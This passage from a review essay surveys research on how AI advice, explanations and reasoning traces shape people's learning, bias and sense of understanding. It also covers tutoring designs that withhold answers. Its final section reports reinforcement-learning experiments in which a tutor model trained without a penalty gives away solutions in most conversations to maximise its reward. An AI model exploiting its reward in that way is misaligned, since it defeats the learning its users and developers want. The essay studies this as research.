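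The children who saw one function of a toy concluded that it had no others, because they assumed that the teacher knew everything about it. Chen and colleagues ruled out that mistake by telling people exactly what the AI didn't know. A trace that weighs education against experience may still make those two ratings seem like the only ones that matter. If so, people would need to work out how the missing rating affects the AI's argument, not just know that it is missing.

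### Errors that stay when the AI is gone

In all of these experiments, people could still see the AI's advice when they made their decisions. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, switched the AI off and found that people kept making its mistakes. Their AI gave no reasons for its advice, so the experiment shows that advice can have this effect without an explanation.

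The participants were 86 medical students, mostly in their late teens. They had to decide whether tissue samples showed signs of an invented disease, Lindsay syndrome. Each sample was a square of 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. In half of the versions of the task, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and in the other half the rule was reversed. The steps below use the first rule.

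1. **Practice.** All the students learned the rule and classified 12 samples. Anyone who made more than one mistake in the last six had to read the instructions again and repeat the practice.
2. **Sixty cases.** The researchers randomly chose 43 students to get the AI's advice, a label above each sample that read "positive" or "negative". The other 43 worked alone. The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on the other ten, which were always the samples with 40% dark cells. It called these positive although most of their cells were light. None of these errors came in the first ten cases, so nobody saw the AI fail at the start. No student learned whether an answer was correct.
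3. **Twenty-five cases alone.** Everyone now worked without AI. Five of the samples had 40% dark cells, and another five had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule couldn't settle them.

| Samples | Students who had the AI | Students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% dark, errors during the 60 cases | 35% | 1% |
| 40% dark, errors afterwards, all working alone | 26% | 1% |
| Other clear samples, errors afterwards | 0% | 2% |
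| Half dark and half light, classified in the direction of the AI's error | 76% | 39% |

The task was easy, since students in the comparison group almost never made this mistake. The students with AI had passed the same practice, so they knew the rule, and they had the sample in front of them. They still followed the wrong label about a third of the time. After the labels were removed, they made the same error about three-quarters as often as before, which is an acquired bias in the sense used here.

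The students' answers on the evenly divided samples suggest that they had learned a new boundary between positive and negative. A student who saw the AI label samples with 40% dark cells positive and samples with 30% dark cells negative may have moved her boundary to somewhere between the two. She would then call a sample with 50% dark cells positive, although the AI never classified one for her. This would also explain why she had no trouble with the clearer samples. Vicente and colleagues conclude that people can learn a new criterion just by seeing cases with their labels.

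The students who had used the AI also learned something useful from it, and they made slightly fewer errors than the control group on the other clear samples. The control group made so few errors on these that the AI's users could improve on them only a little. On the 20 clear samples at the end, however, the students who had used the AI made about 1.3 errors on average, and the control group about 0.35.

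The task was simple and used an invented disease. The final test came straight after the rest, so nobody knows whether the bias would have lasted until the next day. Real doctors also find out how some of their patients do, which gives them a chance to unlearn a mistake. But a person might use a real system for years, and its errors would rarely be as easy to see as a majority of yellow cells. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues (2024) in which clinicians repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions and changed how they made decisions, apparently without intending to.

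The same process can also improve people's performance. Players of the board game Go made more accurate and more original moves after strong Go programs appeared, according to research by Shin and colleagues that Vicente and colleagues mention. Shin and colleagues thought that players might need access to a program's reasoning to learn from it. The tissue experiment shows that people can learn a simple error without seeing an AI's reasoning, although a rule about colours is much easier to guess than a strategy in Go.

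### Wrong reasons for right answers

An explanation can teach an error even when the recommendation is correct. Suppose an AI correctly labels a photograph of a church as Gothic but explains that Gothic churches have round arches. In fact, pointed arches are typical of Gothic buildings, and round arches are typical of the older Romanesque style. The reader gets this church right, but if she learns from the explanation, she will mistake the next Romanesque church for Gothic. The AI's good record gives her no reason to doubt what she learned.

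In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style with help from an AI. Correct advice paired with an incorrect explanation led people to infer faulty ways of reasoning, and the harm continued after they stopped working with the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews the experiment and describes harm to both the joint performance of people and AI and people's ability to do the task alone.

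This is more direct evidence about explanations than the tissue experiment, because the recommendation can't have caused the harm. Someone who had copied only the labels would have seen correct examples of each style, so people must have learned something wrong from the reasons.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* objects that such studies measure how accurately people and AI decide together, so wrong explanations may simply change how much people trust the AI. This is a fair objection for decisions people make with the AI's help, but it applies less to a test without AI, where there is no advice to trust or distrust. A better objection is that the researchers compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones, while real explanations are more often mostly right with one bad step. The experiment doesn't show how much harm such a step would do.

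Other experiments have found immediate harm from the same combination. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with help from an imperfect AI. They did worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors. Correct explanations also misled them when the AI was wrong, because the accurate observations made them more willing to accept the false conclusion. Explanations helped when their accuracy matched that of the advice.

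Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) studied logic puzzles in which correct advice came with misleading explanations, and also found that the explanations influenced people. They describe a "halo effect", in which people think better of the explanation because they think well of the advice.

A test that measures only whether people reached the right answer can miss this kind of harm. Giving people a transfer problem or asking them why the answer is right would reveal the false reason.

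The ideal experiment would give two groups the same mistaken recommendations, explain them to only one group, and then measure which group kept more of the errors. None of these studies did this. Khanna and colleagues compared the same wrong advice with and without reasons but didn't test people afterwards, and the people Vicente and colleagues tested afterwards had been given no reasons. Reasons might make people more likely to keep an error, because a person who remembers a reason can apply it to new cases. They might also help careful readers notice the error.

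### What a warning can do

The students in the tissue experiment were not told how often the AI was wrong. Vicente and Matute repeated the task in three experiments and told some people about the AI's errors beforehand.

In the first experiment, one group of students heard that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another heard that 80% were correct, and a third heard nothing about its accuracy. The first two statements are equivalent and roughly accurate, since the AI was wrong on ten of the 60 cases. While they had the AI, students followed its systematic error 13% of the time if they had heard about wrong recommendations, 20% if they had heard about correct ones and 29% if they had heard neither. Once they worked alone, these figures fell to 7%, 13% and 19%.

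The order is the same each time, and it fits the earlier findings on framing, but the evidence for lasting protection is weaker than it looks from these figures. The only significant difference was between the students who had heard "20% wrong" and those who had heard nothing, and it came late in the part with AI. Once everyone was working alone, the remaining differences could have been due to chance.

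The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, is more convincing. The warning, a couple of sentences at the start, gave no numbers and said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Averaged over the two versions of the task, people who had read it made the AI's error 17% of the time while they had the AI's advice, compared with about 30% for those who hadn't read it. Afterwards, the rates were about 14% and 28%, so the warning roughly halved the bias that people kept.

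The warning did not remove the AI's effect on people's errors. In the third experiment, Vicente and Matute added a group who read the warning but classified every sample alone. People who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than this group. In the first two experiments, warnings also made no significant difference to how people classified the evenly divided samples, where the AI's former users could extend its error to cases it had never judged.

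Noticing the AI's mistakes also protected people less than one might hope. In the first experiment, the students who had heard nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed afterwards that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, which was closer to the truth than either other group's guess. In the second, 82% of people who received no warning said they had noticed errors. They may have noticed some wrong labels but followed others, or noticed them too late.

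In this task, anyone who became suspicious could look at the sample again. If Khanna and colleagues' students had read the same warning, they might have become just as suspicious, but they would still have had to answer the question themselves to find out whether atorvastatin was the right drug.

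## Why people misjudge how much they have understood

Someone who reads an AI's explanation has to judge whether she has understood it before she can decide whether to stop reading, ask another question or try a problem alone. Similarly, a student who has read a warning will look at a tissue sample again only if she doubts her answer. People are often bad at judging their own understanding, and a clear explanation can make them worse at it.

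### How a zipper works

Most people would say they know how a zipper works, because they know that pulling the slider up closes it. Fewer could explain that the slider brings the two rows of teeth together at an angle, so that each tooth slips into the gap between two others.

Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

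1. People learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

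People rated their understanding of something higher before they tried to explain it than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. This makes sense, because a person who can't name a capital finds out at once, but she can use a zipper for years without needing to know how its teeth work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with her phone, not how it uses radio waves.

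*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three studies in which explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people said they knew less about how snow forms. This complicates the usual account, which is that trying to explain something reveals the gaps in what you know about it. The attempt may therefore make people more modest in general, without showing them which part they need to study again.

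People overestimate how well they understand familiar things such as zippers and snow. Explanations from someone else can produce a similar illusion, as Cruz and Lombrozo found in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, a set of nine experiments with 6,698 people. One circular explanation for why some candy gives off sparks when crushed was simply that crushing it can result in visible light. People found this explanation more satisfying, but no more comprehensible, when it also mentioned that "charged leptons collide". Invented technical words had the same effect. People apparently noticed a gap in the circular explanation and assumed that the unfamiliar term filled it.

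Jargon didn't improve people's opinion of complete explanations, which set out each step from the crushing to the light, and people were less satisfied when it replaced plain words. Asking people to write their own explanation also reduced the illusion. Their satisfaction with the circular answers fell if the answers contained jargon but rose slightly if they didn't. General modesty can't easily explain that difference, so trying to write an explanation probably did help people notice what the jargon had hidden.

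*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake information they can easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge. When they can ask a chatbot for an answer, they can easily avoid ever trying to explain the subject themselves, so they have little occasion to discover the mistake.

### The class that felt worse

In the zipper studies, people overestimated what they knew. In a physics class, students' feelings also led them to prefer the kind of teaching they learned less from.

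Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard between two rooms. In a class on static equilibrium, students in one room listened to a polished lecture and filled in the solutions to sample problems along with the instructor. Students in the other room first tried the same problems in small groups, then got the same solutions. For the next class, on fluids, the rooms swapped methods. Both rooms used the same slides and handouts.

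At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test. They scored 0.46 SD higher after the group work than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. After the lecture, they were also more likely to say they wanted all their physics classes taught that way.

In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 called the group-work classes disjointed, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the effort these classes required as a sign that they were learning badly. Students who rated the instructor as effective, which interviewees mostly took to mean clear, organised and smooth, felt they had learned 0.51 SD more than those who didn't. This correlation is weak evidence that smooth teaching made them feel they had learned more, since students who feel they have learned a lot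 will probably call the teacher effective. An earlier experiment they cite is more convincing. Students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Those who watched the second lecturer gave lower predictions of how much they would remember, but they remembered just as much.

Students who already knew more physics judged their own learning somewhat more accurately. Beginners need explanations most, but they are also the least able to tell whether an explanation has helped them.

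The Harvard experiment compared only two classes, and students took the test immediately. But students report the same feeling about whole courses. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. Those courses may have differed in other ways. The feeling can also change. In another physics course, the instructor spent 20 minutes early in the semester explaining why effort can feel like failure. By the end of the semester, more than 65% of the students said they had a higher opinion of active teaching than before, though some might have changed their minds anyway.

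### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace resembles the lecture in that the reader watches someone else work through the problem. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's performance and their estimates of it. They gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the American law-school admission test, with an AI in a chat window. One group saw only GPT-5's answer, and another saw the answer with a short summary of GPT-5's reasoning. A third group saw a full trace from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and then had to press a button to see the answer. Afterwards, everyone estimated how many problems they had solved correctly.

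| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Appeal (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Summaries made people like and trust the AI more but didn't help them solve more problems. People who saw full traces solved fewer problems than either of the other groups and didn't notice, since they estimated their scores just as highly.

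The length of the trace may not have caused the lower scores, because the full traces came from a different model and only the group that received them had to press a button. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is less confounded, since GPT-5 produced both.

People in every group overestimated their scores, and their estimates were almost unrelated to how many problems they had solved. But nobody worked without AI, so the experiment can't show that the AI caused the overestimation. The researchers also deliberately included problems that the models got wrong, and each model solved only five of the ten problems. Someone who assumed the AI was about as reliable as usual would have expected to do well.

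Fernandes and colleagues also tested whether trust or the tool's appeal (how interesting and exciting people found it) could explain the link between traces and overestimation. When they considered both together, a rise of one SD in appeal went with 0.15 SD more overestimation, while the figure for trust was 0.09 and not significant. They take this as support for the idea that people mistake the ease of reading fluent text for their own competence.

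The evidence that a tool's appeal contributes to this misjudgment is suggestive, while the evidence for ease is indirect. People who found the tool appealing also tended to trust it, so the effects of appeal and trust are hard to separate, and people who thought they had done well may have liked the tool for that reason. The researchers didn't test the role of ease separately, and people rated all three versions about equally usable.

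People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. Self-reports therefore seem to be a poor measure of whether people are checking an AI's reasoning.

### Feeling that one understands a model

Charts of the features that influenced an AI's prediction can be hard to read. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether written explanations help. The study's 128 participants saw seven such charts, on subjects from credit risk to faulty circuit boards, both with and without explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the explanations, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Almost all the rise in trust went together with the rise in perceived understanding.

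Truss and colleagues did not test people's understanding. People didn't answer questions about the charts, look for wrong predictions or decide whether to follow a prediction. Truss and colleagues accept that the explanations may have helped people understand or may only have created an illusion of understanding, and they recommend that future studies measure comprehension, error detection and reliance.

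Two details of the study give some reason to suspect an illusion of understanding. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with a six-part explanation than on pages without one, a difference that could be due to chance, so many of them probably skimmed the text. The researchers had also told the model to mention any improvements in accuracy. According to the explanation of the circuit-board chart, for instance, such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That figure may be a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help people read the chart.

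### Students who were nearly right about AI

People sometimes judge accurately how much AI has taught them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes allowed some students to use AI while studying and had others study without it. After the second unaided test, they asked students how many of the ten questions they had got right, and how many they would have got right in the other group. Students who had been allowed to use AI thought it had raised their scores by 3.0 percentage points on average, close to the measured gain of 3.9 points. Students who had studied without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points.

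Other results from the trial also count against the idea that an appealing tool always makes people overestimate what they know. Students who used AI seem to have enjoyed the task more, but right after studying, both groups rated their knowledge at a little under 5 out of 10. The AI group then did better on the first test.

The average predicted gain of 3.0 points was accurate, but individual students' predictions could have been far off. On a ten-question test, a student who counts in whole questions can predict a gain of 0 or 10 points, but not 3, so the average must combine many predictions of no effect with some larger gains and losses. Students in both groups also underestimated their own scores, guessing about 37% or 38% when the true average was 51%. Those who had used AI thought it had raised other students' scores by 11.2 points.

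Experience with AI doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues of experienced programmers, who believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The Middlebury students had an advantage over the programmers because they had just tried to answer questions without the AI. Such a test may make people's beliefs more accurate, although the trial wasn't designed to show this.

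Many of the students also realised that the effect depends on the user. When the researchers asked how AI affects learning in college, 55% of the answers they analysed mentioned how students use it.

### From a clear explanation to a high rating

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. A user might click a thumbs-up or choose the better of two replies, and training then makes similar replies more likely. Suppose the student solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 rates the help she gets.

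1. One reply gives her the full solution with a tidy paragraph about brackets, and she feels she understands it. Another asks her to put 10 in place of x and compare the two sides of her first step, which feels like work.
2. She gives the full solution the higher rating, before she has tried another equation.
3. Training on many such ratings makes the model more likely to give full solutions.
4. The next day she expands 5(x − 2) as 5x − 2. Her mistake has no effect on the training, which would have gone the same way if she had learned a great deal.

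The physics experiment suggests roughly how strong the preference in the second step could be. If students' feelings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.56 SD means that a randomly chosen student from the lecture would report a stronger feeling of learning than one from the group work about 65% of the time. But the student from the group work would get the higher test score about 63% of the time. A developer who collected thousands of comparisons based on that feeling would see a clear preference for the lecture, and collecting more would increase their confidence in the wrong choice.

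Researchers have shown that people can feel they have learned more when they have learned less, and that summaries of an AI's reasoning can make people like and trust the AI more without improving their performance. A 2017 meta-analysis by Uttl and colleagues, which Deslauriers and colleagues cite, concluded that students' ratings of human teachers are unrelated to how much the students learn.

The rest of the argument is inference, because none of these researchers trained a model on users' ratings and then tested what people learned from it. Users may rate a chatbot differently from a lecturer, and developers also train models in other ways, such as by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

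People can also rate good explanations more highly. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants gave complete explanations in plain words an average satisfaction rating of 4.4, compared with 2.8 for circular ones, so training on such ratings should discourage empty answers. The students at Middlebury enjoyed studying with AI and also learned more. Ratings are probably most misleading when both replies are correct but one leaves some of the work to the student, as in the physics class. The tutoring research suggests that doing this work often helps the student solve the next problem.

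The timing of the rating may matter too. Cruz and Lombrozo found that after people tried to answer a follow-up question, they were less satisfied with circular explanations full of jargon. The algebra student might rate the full solution lower if the chatbot asked for her rating after she had tried 5(x − 2) alone and learned she was wrong.

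## Designing and training models to leave the reasoning to the user

Developers would learn something different from the algebra student if they asked for her rating after she had tried 5(x − 2). They can also change the help itself, so that she has to finish some of the reasoning before she can use it. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly by leaving out part of the recommendation and reasons that users normally receive.

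### Explaining without recommending

Suppose someone has to say which of two meals contains more fat, and one of them includes avocado. An AI could tell her to pick that meal because avocados are a significant source of fat. Or it could give her only the fact about avocados and let her pick.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) compared these kinds of help in three experiments, each with 221 to 268 people. Each nutritional fact came up in three questions about different meals, mixed in with questions about other facts. One question measured what participants already knew, one came with help, and one measured what they had learned. The simulated AI was always right, but participants were told it was right only most of the time.

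The table gives learning as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who goes from 50% to 67% correct, for example, scores 0.34. In each experiment, the same people also got ordinary feedback on some questions. After they chose an answer, they were told whether it was correct, with or without the explanation.

| Help from the AI | Learning with this help | Learning from feedback without the explanation | Learning from feedback with the explanation |
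|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

People learned from the AI's explanation only when no recommendation came with it. While they had the AI's help, they also did at least as well on this task without the recommendation as with it. A replication with at least 270 people gave the same results.

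The middle row is puzzling. These people made their own choice and then saw the right answer and the reason for it, as did the people who got feedback with an explanation, yet only the feedback group learned something. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation without thinking about the reason. Another difference is that people who were told "not quite" knew they were wrong and could read the explanation to find out why, while people who got a recommendation from a fallible assistant knew only that it differed from their choice.

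The task left people very little reasoning to do. Once someone knows that avocados are fatty, she only has to find the avocado. Even this small step helped, which is encouraging, but a doctor who gets an explanation without a recommendation has far more left to work out. The experiment also took about six minutes, so the test measured what people remembered almost immediately afterward. Because the AI was never wrong, the experiments can't show whether people would have noticed a false explanation.

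### Answering the mistake a person is likely to make

People can still learn from a recommendation if the explanation addresses what they would otherwise have thought. People who ask why often have an alternative in mind. A patient who asks why she should take up swimming may want to know why she can't just do Pilates. A contrastive explanation answers that question by comparing the recommended option with the alternative.

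Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built an AI that predicts the alternative. They asked an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, to choose exercises for invented characters, and lay people to do the same. From these choices they estimated how much weight each group gives to considerations such as a character's goals and fitness. For each new character, the system picks the expert's favourite exercise and the one a lay person would most likely choose by mistake. It then computes, for each consideration,

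difference = expert's weighted score for the recommended exercise − expert's weighted score for the likely mistake

Suppose a character wants to lose weight and prefers to exercise alone. In invented numbers, swimming might score 3 for its effect on the heart and lungs and 1 for being possible alone, while pilates scores 0 and 1. The differences are 3 and 0, so the explanation covers only the heart and lungs. An ordinary explanation would list both advantages of swimming, although pilates can also be done alone. GPT-4 turned such differences into sentences.

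The 628 people in the experiment chose the best of seven exercises for each character. They did five tasks alone, then 14 with one kind of help or none, then five more alone. The AI was right in about 71% of the tasks. The scores below take people's starting scores into account.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | n/a |
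| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, after she made it | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the likely mistake, before she chose | 47% | 58% |

People who read explanations contrasting the recommendation with the mistake they were likely to make did 0.35 SD better alone than people who read ordinary reasons (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). Both groups saw a recommendation, so this is good evidence that the content of an explanation matters. The evidence that predicting the mistake matters is weaker, because the advantage over contrasts with a random alternative was only marginally significant.

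The comparison with people who had no AI is weaker than it looks because Buçinca and colleagues excluded low scorers only among people who had AI help. They removed those who scored below 20% during the middle tasks, while some weak performers stayed in the group without AI.

Contrasts didn't protect people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it more than half of the time, whatever kind of explanation they read. This was partly because of the experiment's design. Whenever the AI recommended the wrong exercise, the system compared it with an even worse one, so the explanation never drew attention to the right answer. A real system could easily do the same, because an AI that is mistaken about the best option may well be mistaken about the alternatives.

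Even without a separate model of lay people's choices, a chatbot can try to compare its answer with the one a learner probably has in mind. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) includes written instructions for a chatbot to act as a "reasoning coach" by anticipating that alternative, explaining where the two answers differ, and adding counterarguments. The chatbot adds this comparison without withholding its own answer.

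### Questions and criticism

An AI can also phrase its reason as a question. Suppose someone reads an argument that the public must have opposed the Seattle strike because it ended within days. An AI could write that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a strike can end quickly for other reasons. Or it could ask, "If a strike ends within days, does it follow that the public opposed it?" The reader then has to think of the other reasons herself.

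In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people judge whether statements were logically valid. People who got questions from an AI were better at spotting flawed statements than people who got ordinary explanations or no feedback. The people who got questions were also more inclined to check the information against other sources, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*.

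That wish to check could help people catch invented evidence. But people could see the AI's questions while they judged the statements, so the result shows that the questions helped at the time, not whether anyone became better at asking such questions alone.

Criticism goes further, because it starts from the person's own argument. In Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, people estimated house prices with a system that never revealed its own estimate. It worked in roughly four steps:

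1. The person explains why she thinks the house will sell for a certain price.
2. The system uses a prediction model to vary the details in her argument and find where it breaks down. If she relies on the third bathroom, for instance, it could check how much a similar house with two bathrooms would cost.
3. She has to reconsider that part of her argument.
4. Only then does the system suggest how to correct the weight she gave to each detail.

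When the AI was wrong, people who used this system were misled less often than people who received ordinary recommendations. They also made less use of the AI when it was right, and the task took them more mental effort.

If the AI is usually right, a system that makes people more sceptical of good and bad advice to the same degree will do more harm than good to their immediate decisions. It may still be worth using if it makes people better judges, but Tian and colleagues didn't test participants' critical thinking and studied them in only one session.

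### Changing how students use the same chatbot

Schools can tell students how to use a chatbot, even though they usually can't redesign it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* lists six trials that randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same tool. In the Turkish trial, students with the guarded chatbot scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the exam than students with the plain chatbot.

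Guidance also helped in three of the other trials. Hou and colleagues led learners through a structured sequence of prompts, which raised later test scores by 0.78 SD. In a trial by Gallegos, written guidance raised later test scores by 0.22 SD. Kreijkes and colleagues required students to take notes as well as use the AI, and these students scored 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher.

The remaining two trials found no benefit for test scores. Bassner and colleagues compared ordinary ChatGPT with a tutor designed to guide students step by step, and found no detectable difference in how much students learned. Franco and colleagues gave students written guidance. The students then pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better in the exam.

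Hou's result is so much larger than the rest that it probably isn't a good guide to what a typical school could expect. Contractor and Reyes cite Kraft's review of 747 trials of educational programmes, in which the median effect was 0.10 SD. By that standard, the gains from note-taking and from Gallegos's guidance are respectable for such cheap measures.

*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, followed students in a summer statistics course at the University of Tehran. Some practised without AI, some used a chatbot freely, and some used the same chatbot after learning six rules. The rules were to ask for reasoning before answers, have concepts explained, request one hint at a time, practise actively, check what the chatbot wrote, and not use it in tests. On average, transcripts from students taught the rules satisfied 3.2 of the six, compared with 2.4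 for those who used the chatbot freely.

In the last round of practice, the free users averaged 66% and the guided users 52%. On the quiz that followed, which they took without AI, the guided users averaged 73% and the free users 57%. The guided users also scored 14 points higher on the final exam two weeks later, but that difference could be due to chance.

These figures come from only 37 students, who were not randomly assigned to groups. Amanlou and colleagues also moved four students between the two AI groups based on how those students had used the chatbot. The guided group therefore includes students who chose to work in a guided way and might have done well on the quiz anyway.

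*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of building the guidance into GPTutor, a system that helped students at an American university learn to write mathematical proofs. One part was a chatbot instructed to ask guiding questions and give partial hints. The other accepted only a written attempt at a proof and marked the passages that needed work, without a conversation.

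The researchers randomly chose which students got GPTutor after the first of three midterm exams and which got it after the second. While only the first group had access, its homework scores were 2.7 points higher than the other group's, but its exam scores were no different. Between the second and third exams, when everyone had access, heavier use of the chatbot was associated with lower scores afterward, by about three points for every 100 additional messages. Use of the proof reviewer showed no such pattern.

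Struggling students used both tools more, so the chatbot may not have caused the lower scores. Chen and colleagues accounted for earlier exam results, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. They also found that the chatbot had followed its instruction to withhold answers in all 80 of the sessions they checked. Some students kept pressing it for solutions anyway, so withholding answers may not be enough to get students to do the reasoning themselves.

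### What these designs cost

People often dislike help that makes them work. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who chose an exercise and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent, less free and less connected to the AI than people who read a contrast before choosing. The two groups learned about the same amount. Since developers train models partly on users' ratings, they could easily discard a good design because users rate it poorly.

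Some designs burden people less than others, though. Explanations that drew a contrast with a likely mistake didn't make the task feel more demanding, and they left people feeling freer than ordinary explanations did, perhaps because people saw two options. People may find it easier to accept designs that change the content of an explanation than designs that add a step.

These designs also help some people more than others. In the nutrition experiments, people who enjoy thinking hard learned more from explanations alone (0.39) than people who enjoy it less (0.26), although the two groups learned about equally from ordinary feedback. Contrasts with a likely mistake were more helpful to people inclined to consider opposing views than to people who aren't. If developers adopt these designs for everyone, the users who already think critically may therefore benefit most.

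Users can also leave a tutor that withholds answers. Students in the proof course were free to use other resources outside the exams, so anyone GPTutor refused could ask another chatbot. Such a tutor can therefore do well in a laboratory, where people have no alternative, but accomplish little at home. *AI-framed questioning*, part of Microsoft's design guidance, recommends questions to reduce over-reliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with the system's actual users.

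### Who chooses the question

None of these experiments tested whether the designs steer people's opinions. They used questions about nutrition, exercise, logic, house prices and school subjects, where researchers could mark answers as right or wrong. A design that leaves people to find a correct answer themselves may still influence which considerations they weigh when a question has no correct answer.

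Leaving out the recommendation is not enough. GPT-4o's default strike summaries and the chatbots that discussed personal dilemmas weren't supposed to recommend anything, yet both seem to have influenced people.

The wording of a question can by itself steer the answer. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents. People estimated higher speeds if they were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other than if the question used the word "hit".

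A fairly worded question can still direct the reader to only part of a subject. A chatbot designed to have the reader of the Seattle answer think for herself could ask how the strikers kept people fed, or what the strike meant for someone who needed to get to work. Both are good questions, but each emphasizes one part of the strike, and working out her own answer may strengthen that emphasis, as self-explanation can.

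Contrasts carry a similar risk, since whoever picks the alternative decides what the recommendation is compared with. There is a hint of this in the exercise experiment. In earlier research, people who made their own choice before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, but in this experiment they followed wrong advice as often as anyone else. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a direct argument against a person's own choice was more persuasive than a general explanation. They proposed this after seeing the results, but if they are right, a design intended to improve people's thinking may also make them easier to convince.

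### Rewarding a tutor for its student's success

Instructions such as "ask guiding questions" have a limited effect, because developers have trained most chatbots to give answers. Developers can instead train the model to teach. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high score.

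The difficulty is deciding what to score. Real students are slow and expensive, and their exam comes weeks later, so the researchers used a second language model as the student. Training repeated the following steps for 10,000 mathematics problems:

1. The tutor model and the student model discuss a problem for up to 16 turns. The tutor can plan its messages in text that the student doesn't see.
2. The student model then tries the problem several times. The share of correct answers is the success score, r_sol.
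3. Another model, acting as judge, reads the conversation and checks whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it was helpful. If it passes every check, the teaching score, r_ped, is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. The tutor receives a reward for the whole conversation.
5. The tutor has eight such conversations about each problem. Training makes it more likely to write what it wrote in those with above-average rewards.

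The reward is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)·λ

where λ is the penalty for failing the judge's checks. Suppose the problem is 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. If the tutor writes that x is 17, the student gets it right every time, and the reward is 1 − λ. If the tutor only hints that the 3 multiplies both terms, the student might succeed in 60% of its attempts, for a reward of 0.6. With no penalty, giving the answer away earns more. Hinting earns more as soon as λ is above 0.4.

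The results are consistent with this reasoning. The table shows how much the student model improved after talking to the tutor and how often the tutor gave away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
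| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0, Google's teaching model | 4.3 | 0.9% |
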